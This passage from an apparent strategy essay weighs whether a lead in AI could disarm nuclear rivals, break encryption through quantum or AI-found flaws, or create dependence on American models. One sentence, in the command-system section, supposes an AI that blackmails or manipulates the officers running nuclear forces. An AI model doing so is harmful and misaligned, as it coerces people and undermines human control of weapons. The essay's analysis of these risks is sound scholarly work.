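| 300 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 300 | 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |

A state with thirty weapons is therefore in much more danger than one with hundreds, and a state that feels threatened has a reason to build more. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine is far worse for the attacker than missing one truck.

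*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attack. The attacker breaks even when success is worth

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If the cost of the attack itself is small enough to ignore, a strike with a 5 percent chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth more than nineteen times the damage from retaliation. With a 90 percent chance, victory has to be worth more than a ninth of the damage, which is still a great deal if retaliation would destroy several cities. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the leader has nothing to fear from a second strike. Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about that assumption, so the model can't be used to settle their disagreement.

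The figures in the table also depend on the weapons failing independently. Suppose all 300 launchers run on the same software and the attacker has found what looks like a flaw in it. There is a 99 percent chance that the flaw disables every launcher and a 1 percent chance that it disables none. Each weapon still has a 99 percent chance of being lost, and the average number of survivors is still three. But the chance of disabling all 300 rises from 5 percent to 99 percent, and if the attack fails, the attacker faces all 300 weapons.

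A shared flaw is thus much more dangerous to the defender than a steady improvement in the attacker's aim. Defenders usually protect against shared flaws by keeping several kinds of weapons. If an arsenal has submarines, trucks and aircraft that share no important parts, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in each kind, its chance of finding all three flaws is one in a thousand. Shared flaws can also hurt the attacker, since a decoy that fools one of its sensors may fool every other sensor of that type.

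### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find. AI might be able to combine faint signals from many sensors and detect a submarine that human analysts would miss, but Winter-Levy doubts that this would expose a whole fleet. The oceans are enormous and noisy, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The defender can also add decoys and keep its submarines in waters it guards. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put some of their submarines in large lakes.

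Submarines were easier to track in at least one period, from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was rather good at following Soviet submarines. These were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The Navy never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

AI might leave defenders less time to adapt. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. The paper offers this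 as an illustration, not a prediction. Still, it shows a weakness in the defender's position, because although AI can help design a better decoy in a week, a new fleet takes decades to build.

China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images and intercepted signals for them, and could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to watch. Many countermeasures are cheap, such as nets over roads, dummy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud, and a state can use them without matching the leader's AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that finding a launcher does not destroy it. The attacker still has to send the location to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. One counterargument is that an attacker might track every launcher continuously and strike much faster.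 Horowitz accepts that this is conceivable but thinks it puts a lot of faith in uncertain technology.

The defender can also make choices at random. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses among several plans of attack by flipping a coin in private. No AI could predict the result, because it could not get the detailed information it would need. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place the same way. This keeps an AI from predicting where the launcher will go but doesn't keep a satellite from seeing it, so it helps only if the defender can also hide the launcher.

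Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that more data will never give an attacker a complete picture. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, reviewing the book, describes one of Geist's two reasons: some of the data will be wrong, and an enemy may have planted it (Lin, 2025). To decide which reports to ignore, the attacker needs a theory about its sources, but it can only check that theory against other reports that may also be wrong.

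His other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose an attacker has 300 radar contacts, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the attacker can judge each contact separately, it needs only 300 decisions. But if the decoys move in patterns that imitate a real unit, every judgement depends on the others, and the work can grow too fast for any computer.

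Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to this argument. The mathematics concerns the worst case, which the attacker may never meet, and computers can often find approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. These are good objections about ordinary battles, but they matter less for a disarming strike. An approximate method that finds nine launchers in ten is very useful on a battlefield, but it leaves thirty of 300 nuclear weapons. The defender will also try to create the worst case. Winter-Levy, who shares most of Geist's doubts, would not go as far as calling these problems unsolvable for very advanced AI.

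Fearon's strongest argument is probably that nobody can rehearse the attack. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but engineers can test it and fix what goes wrong. A first strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to spoil it, and thousands of steps would have to work. An AI could predict that the strike would succeed, but its owner would have little way of knowing whether the prediction was reliable. The objection is weaker for tracking submarines, because a navy can follow them for years in peacetime and check some of its results. Even then, it could be confident of finding them but unsure of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal at once. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president who heard that an AI knew the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon would simply believe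 it.

### Attacking the command system

An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and a nuclear command system contains a lot of software. The standard defence is an air gap, which physically separates the important computers from outside networks. States also use flying command posts, bunkers as much as 700 metres underground, and several communication systems that work in different ways.

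An air gap does not protect the officers who run the system. Fearon himself imagines an AI that identifies, blackmails or manipulates them, and admits that he does not know what could be done about an AI able to do this to a country's leaders. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

A more ordinary cyberattack would probably disrupt the defender's communications only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired the damage. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, since the defender might mistake a test for the start of a war.

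Some states have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, and Russia reportedly still has it. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements make it harder to gain from attacking a command system, but they also make a mistake more dangerous.

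### Near-perfect missile defence

Missile defence matters most in combination with a first strike, because an attacker that could shoot down the few surviving missiles would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, defences that stopped nine in ten of the survivors would raise the chance that nothing gets through from 5 percent to 74 percent.

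Aschenbrenner argues that defences can work, citing an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent. Israel could tolerate the remaining 1 percent because the warheads were not nuclear, but if they had been, the same rate would have let three nuclear warheads through. Long-range missiles are also faster than most of what Iran fired and can release decoys in space. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

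*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival is too expensive, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to build more. But if AI does most of the leader's engineering, its interceptors might cost only $100,000 each, and the side with the missiles would run out of money first.

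Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. To reach $100,000, costs would have to fall by a factor of a hundred. Even a factor of ten is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending, so if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because many parts are expensive mainly due to the design and testing that went into them.

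His argument also depends on the rival staying far behind. A state that gets similar AI nine months after the leader will get similar savings with the same delay, long before the leader could finish a shield in space. The danger is greater for a state that falls years behind, or one whose AI is good enough but whose factories cannot keep up.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon notes that governments fail to keep out enormous quantities of smuggled drugs, and asks why they would do better with small nuclear devices. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon doubts that AI would detect every such attempt. These alternatives make it very hard to disarm a determined state completely. They would also be frightening,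 because a government that found a foreign nuclear device in one of its ports would probably not see it as defensive.

### Weapons that nobody has thought of

When every specific proposal has a countermeasure, people who expect AI to disarm nuclear powers can still argue that a superintelligence would think of something else. Aschenbrenner suggests, for example, a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues list "unknown unknowns" among the possible superweapons.

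Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is worth discussing. Racing would make no sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

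He suggests starting with what AI could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, foresee a coin toss it has no information about, or predict the course of a war years ahead. It would also struggle to shorten the delay between inventing a weapon and using it, because thousands of people would have to change how they work.

Fearon's complaint is fair to some of his opponents but not all. Pimpale names a mechanism and gives numbers that others can check. Aschenbrenner's tiny drones and submarine-hunting sensors are also specific enough to dispute. Fearon sometimes gives the defender the same freedom that he denies the attacker. For instance, he writes that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to protect a command system's radio links.

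Important weapons can also come as a surprise. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine". Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. A strategist in 1933 who considered only known weapons would have missed the most important one. It seems reasonable to give unforeseen weapons some weight, and more the longer one side has a superintelligence to itself. But the possibility of such weapons doesn't show who would benefit, since an unforeseen invention might make submarines easier to find or easier to hide.

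### When confidence weakens

A lead in AI could do a lot of harm without disarming a nuclear power, because a government does not know how likely its weapons are to survive a first strike and may act on its fears. Horowitz argues that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more risks it will take with automation and fast launch procedures. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any weapon has exploded. It might also let lower-ranking officers fire without a new order.

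These measures make a disarming strike harder, but they also make an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states which fear for their weapons will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. An officer in Petrov's position would then have less room to treat a warning as a malfunction. Smaller precautions also carry risks. Winter-Levy mentions that launchers which drive faster to avoid detection will have more accidents.

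A threatened state can also build more weapons. In the table above, doubling the arsenal from 300 to 600 cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. Its rival may then expand its own forces, and both may end up poorer and more hostile. The threatened state might also consider sabotaging its rival's AI projects before it falls further behind.

How quickly the defender reacts depends partly on what it can see. Winter-Levy points out that other states would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile shield. They might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already collected. A quiet improvement could create a dangerous period in which the leader knows far more than its rival suspects. If AI progressed from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, several such periods might follow one another too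 quickly for any defence ministry to respond. Even so, a leader might need longer than that to trust its new knowledge enough to risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. The Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty could also calm such a crisis. If both sides use AI to produce decoys and false signals, neither can be sure that a first strike would work, so both have a reason to wait.

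Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether a partial advantage helps the leader to coerce. Many academics think that once a few weapons are certain to survive a first strike, the number hardly matters. American governments have long believed that it does, and have tried to limit the damage an enemy could do. On their view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a state that expects to lose only two can make more believable threats. If they are right, a lead in AI could let a state take more risk in a confrontation with a nuclear power, and so win concessions well before it could disarm its rival.

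### States without nuclear weapons

A state without nuclear weapons has nothing comparable to bargain with. Against such a state, the leader needs only the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, which it can acquire through a series of ordinary improvements. Fearon, who is sceptical about disarming nuclear powers, agrees that AI could help its first users to take territory from others. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

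He does not expect attackers always to benefit. Drones also helped Ukraine hold off Russia, and better sensors and aim tend to favour a dug-in side over one that has to cross open ground. He guesses that AI will favour defence once both sides have it. He is less sure about cyberattacks. If only one side could remove all hostile software from its own systems and shut down the other's communications, its army might have a great advantage, at least for a while. Pruet and colleagues warn that if militarily useful AI requires far more computing power than most countries can afford, some of them could face "military irrelevancy" unless they reach international agreements.

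A nuclear-armed protector can deter an attack on a smaller ally, but only if the state leading in AI believes the protector would risk its own cities for that ally. This is harder to believe if the protector starts to doubt its own second-strike capability, and easier if the protector is the one that takes the lead. An ally of the leading state may therefore be safer from invasion than before.

Even defeat would not guarantee the lasting submission of a state with no such protector. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but after years of fighting it failed to impose its will in either country. Its soldiers, however, had to patrol in person. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator with superintelligence could police a population with millions of obedient robots and watch everyone for signs of dissent. If an occupying power could do the same abroad,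 resistance might no longer wear it down.

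## What a lead in quantum computing and codebreaking would give

A state may be able to read its rival's messages even if it cannot destroy its rival's weapons. People who worry about falling behind in quantum technology usually have this in mind, though some make much broader claims. *The AI Fault Line* (2025), a paper from the US National Defense University, argues that the nation that leads in combining quantum technology with AI will win future conflicts and "define the rules of global order".

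Until recently, the worry about codebreaking depended on a large quantum computer, which nobody had built. But in late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in encryption already in use, so a state might gain a lead in codebreaking from its AI well before anyone has such a computer.

### What a quantum computer could break

Most secure communication combines two kinds of encryption. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key, which they have to agree on first. Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on that key securely. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient publishes, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a software update or a payment order.

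RSA is the oldest public-key method in wide use. Each public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. N usually has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that factoring N on ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations. A machine that did a billion billion operations a second would need about 160 million years. Many newer systems instead use elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem and allow shorter keys.

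In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for the length of a cycle, a step that *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) calls order finding. To factor 15, for example, one can multiply 7 by itself repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length four. The number halfway through the cycle is 4, and subtracting and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. This works because 4² is one more than a multiple of 15, so (4 − 1) × (4 + 1) is a multiple of 15. Some starting numbers don't yield the factors, so one may have to try another.

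For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can work on a combination of a vast number of steps at once. A measurement gives only one result, but the steps interfere like waves, which cancels most of the results that do not fit the length of the cycle.

Symmetric encryption is much safer. The best general quantum attack on it still needs as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. For AES-128, a common symmetric cipher, that is 2⁶⁴ steps, nearly all of which have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, they would take more than half a million years.

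### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make far too many errors for the long calculation needed to break RSA encryption. Most estimates assume about one error in every thousand operations. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into each "logical" qubit, which is much more reliable. According to *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), breaking 2,048-bit RSA takes about 1,330 logical qubits with error rates below one in ten trillion. The paper's design assumes roughly a million physical qubits, or about 750 for each logical one.

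Other designs need far fewer qubits. The figures below come from *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) and earlier work they cite.

| Year of estimate | Type of qubit | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
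|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | superconducting | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | superconducting | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| 2026 | superconducting, "Pinnacle" design | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| 2026 | neutral atoms | RSA-2048 | 67,000 to 102,000 | longer with fewer qubits |
| 2026 | neutral atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | 19,000 to 26,000 | longer with fewer qubits |
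| 2026 | trapped ions | 256-bit elliptic curve | 20,000 | 26 days |
| 2026 | "cat" qubits, which suppress one kind of error | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

From top to bottom, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA falls almost 900-fold in seven years. Part of this comes from better algorithms and part from assuming better hardware. Between 2019 and 2025, when the hardware assumptions stayed similar, the estimate fell by a factor of about 20. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others in a way that a flat chip does not allow, and that nobody has simulated its error correction thoroughly. A small machine like that could be harder to build than a large, simple one.

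Today's quantum computers are still much smaller than a codebreaking machine would need to be. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits, and Quantinuum's Helios, announced in November 2025, has 98. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits but did not run a large calculation on them. The remaining steps to a codebreaking machine are mostly engineering, which makes the date hard to predict. The security researcher Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that predictions vary widely on when, or even whether, such a machine will exist.

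### Recording messages now to read them later

A state can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once it has a capable quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its secret networks, believes adversaries are already doing this. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years, while most people need not care whether someone can read their shopping history by then.

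Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, devised a rule for deciding when to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until a rival has a quantum computer that can break it. If X + Y is greater than Z, some of the data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

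Suppose a state's data must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 7, and a rival will have a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 12. A message sent in year 1 is safe, because it only has to stay secret until year 11. A message sent in year 3 has to stay secret until year 13, but the rival can read it in year 12. If the rival recorded the traffic sent between year 2 and the end of the switch in year 7, it can read all of it while it still matters. To avoid this, the state would have to finish the switch in two years instead of seven.

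If the machine arrives in year 8 instead, even messages sent in the past two years are at risk, and changing the encryption cannot protect them. The state can only prepare for their exposure, for instance by replacing passwords or moving agents named in them.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect the key exchange of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. By Mosca's rule, an agency that still uses the old encryption in 2034 for secrets that must be kept for ten years is relying on no rival having a quantum computer that can break it before 2044. Replacing signatures is less urgent because recording them in advance doesn't help a forger, who has to act while people still trust the old signatures.

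### What AI found in late 2026

The replacement is post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for it in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). The two most important use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given point is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. To keep keys short, these two standards use "structured" lattices, whose points follow a repeating pattern.

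On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on some structured lattices. Outside cryptographers, to whom the company had shown the results two weeks earlier, gave their verdict the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). In theory the attack is a large advance, because the computation it needs grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the individual pieces of the lattice get larger. But the standards keep these pieces at a fixed size and add more of them for more security. At the sizes in use, the new attack needs far more computation than the old ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest version.

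Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices, which its other results support. CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve, but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It advises organisations to keep adopting the standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the encryption they replace. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it told organisations to switch to them faster and called for new projections of how long the old encryption will last.

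A different set of discoveries caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted a faster switch. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice attack. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the post-quantum standards did not share them (Anthropic, 2026).

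Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA tells operators in its guidance to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but still accepts RSA with long keys. He inferred that the common 256-bit curves are weaker than people thought. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, agrees, and adds that a reliable source told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had recommended the same large curves and long RSA keys before.

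Schneier also warns that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read a message encrypted with it. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years to find one key. If it took 2⁸⁰, the same machine would need two weeks. Without knowing roughly how many steps the new attack takes, one cannot tell whether the discovery gives the United States a new weapon or only a reason to hurry.

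The discoveries also suggest that such a lead may not last long. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too, and Chinese models are probably less than a year behind. The US government is nevertheless trying to control the research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused it at the NSA's request, and the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any important result, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert Reuters interviewed, objects that foreign companies will do the same research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Schneier thinks the pause will help for a few months. If they are right, other states could learn to use the weaknesses years before most organisations, including American ones,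 have replaced the old encryption.

### Why codebreakers rarely make threats

Reading another state's messages does not in itself coerce that state. It is also awkward to use for coercion, because codebreaking works best when the target doesn't know its messages are being read, and a threat works only if the target knows about it.

During the Second World War, Britain read a large part of the German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine and went to great lengths to hide it. In the Mediterranean, British commanders often sent a plane to "discover" a convoy they already knew about before attacking it. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read most of that traffic for about ten months. The Germans made this change only as a precaution. If Britain had threatened Germany with what it knew, it could have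 expected the same to happen on every network.

In 1927 the British government revealed its codebreaking when ministers read deciphered Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow then switched its diplomats to one-time pads, random keys that each side uses once and destroys. No computer can break a properly used one-time pad, so Britain lost one of its best sources.

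Codebreaking has been more useful for coercion when the codebreaker kept it secret and used what it learned to press harder in negotiations. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States wanted Japan to accept six large warships for every ten American ones, while Japan demanded seven. American codebreakers read a telegram from Tokyo that allowed the Japanese delegates to accept six if they had to. The Americans held firm, and Japan accepted six. Japan did not learn why the Americans had been so confident until one of the codebreakers published a book about it in 1931.

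If a rival can read a state's messages, the most realistic danger is probably that the state may lose more in each negotiation than it had to, because the rival knows its limits and which of its allies are wavering. But intercepted messages can also show that a government will not give in, which may persuade the rival not to make a threat.

Blackmail is a partial exception to the conflict between secrecy and threats. Suppose a rival has recorded ten years of a government's encrypted traffic and can now read it. It could threaten to publish evidence of bribes or the names of informants. The government would then replace its broken encryption, or might leave it in place for a while if it blamed a spy or a hacked computer. Either way, the rival would keep its archive and lose at most the ability to read future messages. However, the archive gets less valuable with age, and the rival cannot prove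 that it has deleted every copy, so the victim has little assurance that giving in once will end the matter. Such blackmail seems more likely to work against a minister with something to hide than against a state, which can dismiss the minister.

### Forged signatures

Breaking digital signatures would give a rival something closer to an ordinary weapon than secretly reading messages would. Computers normally install any update with a valid signature, so a rival that could forge the signature of a power company's software supplier might send the company an update that shuts down its equipment. Banks, payment systems and phones depend on signatures in the same way. A rival could openly threaten this kind of damage, but it could not openly threaten to read messages without revealing that it can.

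The rival might have to demonstrate the attack to be believed, and a demonstration would warn everyone. The victim could then stop automatic updates, disconnect important machines or carry new keys by hand. How much this helps depends on how quickly the victim can act. A browser company can replace its signature method in weeks. A dam or a satellite may contain a chip that accepts only one method, and the NSA warns that such equipment may need costly replacement. Until it is replaced, the rival could still carry out its threat, even though the demonstration had shown the victim what the problem was.

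Using forged signatures would also put the attacker at risk. Its own banks and power stations probably use the same signatures, and other states will look for the method once they know forgery is possible. Even the vague American announcement of 2 December led to a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures. Threatening to shut down the whole of a nuclear-armed country would also risk nuclear retaliation. Forged signatures look most useful for coercing a small state that has old equipment and no powerful protector, and only until it replaces that equipment.

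### Protection without a quantum computer

A state without a quantum computer can largely protect its messages by installing new software, whereas software cannot make up for a lack of AI chips. The post-quantum standards are public, and a laptop can run them. Whitehouse says that they already protect about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people with up-to-date devices will get the rest of the protection automatically. Britain did not have to win a race to build a quantum computer to get this protection, and a much poorer country whose citizens use the same browsers gets much of it too.

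A state that fears foreign codebreaking therefore has a strong reason to change its encryption quickly, but a weak reason to race for a quantum computer, since owning one would not keep its messages secret. It might still want one for science, for industry or to read other states' messages.

The new encryption cannot protect traffic that a rival has already recorded. It also depends on new mathematics, and Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA responded to AI codebreaking by adopting methods that cryptographers have studied for much less time than the old ones. A state behind in AI cannot test the new encryption as thoroughly as the leader can, so it has to hope that a leader who finds a flaw will report it. CIRG recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and designing systems so that their owners can replace any one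 method quickly. For its most important links, a government can also distribute long symmetric keys by courier, which is slow and expensive but avoids public-key encryption.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that programmers did before the year 2000 to fix computers that stored years as two digits. A mistake in such an upgrade can disable the systems it was meant to protect. He also notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, even though it has released more useful technical information about the discoveries than anyone else. Foreign governments have even more reason to wonder whether American advice is complete. The two AI companies plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that people who know the details trust the new standards.

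### Quantum sensors and submarines

Quantum sensing is a separate technology from quantum computing, and new encryption does not protect against it. Quantum sensors use atoms or superconducting circuits to measure magnetic fields, gravity or motion very precisely. Some people expect them to make submarines much easier to find.

A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and navies have searched for this disturbance from aircraft since the Second World War. The signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. If today's equipment detects a submarine at 500 metres, such a sensor might do so at 5 kilometres. Fifty drones carrying it at 200 kilometres an hour could then sweep a million square kilometres of ocean in about ten hours, which would seriously endanger submarines.

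Better sensors also pick up more noise. Waves, rocks on the seabed, solar activity and the drone itself all disturb the magnetic field, often more than a distant submarine does. Beyond a certain point, progress depends on separating the signal from this noise, and AI may help with that more than a better sensor would. Measuring gravity looks even less promising. A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so from a distance its gravity hardly differs from that of the surrounding water.

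No public trial has shown a quantum sensor finding submarines across a large stretch of ocean, though a navy that had managed it would have good reason to keep it secret. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported flying an atomic magnetic sensor under a drone off the coast of Shandong, but they used it to map the local magnetic field, not to look for a submarine. Quantum sensors for navigation are closer to practical use. In 2023 the Royal Navy tested a quantum motion sensor at sea that could eventually let a vessel track its position without satellites. A submarine with such a sensor would need to come near the surface less often to check its position, which would make it harder to find.

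## Dependence on another state's AI

A handful of American companies own the best AI models and can stop serving a foreign customer within hours, whereas the encryption that protects a state's messages is free to anyone. How much this matters depends on how much a replacement would cost and how long it would take to get. A ministry that uses AI for everything barely depends on its supplier if it could switch to an equally good model in an afternoon, but depends on it heavily if switching would take five years.

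In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how such dependence gives one state power over another. Either state can stop the trade, and both would lose something, but the one that would lose less and adjust sooner has the advantage. In 1938 Bulgaria did more than half of its trade with Germany, while less than 2 percent of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. If the trade had stopped, Germany would have lost little, but Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for much of its harvest. Hirschman added that people who live off such trade press their own government to stay on good terms with the stronger state, so the stronger state may never have to make a threat. Companies that build their products on an American AI model could lobby their governments in the same way.

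The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks run through a few hubs. Banks, for example, tell each other about cross-border payments mainly through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The United States has done both with SWIFT. After the attacks of September 2001, it obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after heavy pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

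An AI company that serves the world from its own data centres is also a hub. Officials and engineers give it code, contracts and draft policies, which reveal more than payment records do. American courts can order American companies to hand over data, even when it is stored abroad. There is no public evidence that the United States has used AI companies to spy on allied governments, but those governments have to trust that it has not. If a state cuts off a foreign customer's access, it also loses this way of watching that customer.

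### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models. It was the first export control on specific models, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. The US government objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Free Press Journal lists Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan among them. The European Union's cybersecurity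 agency was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

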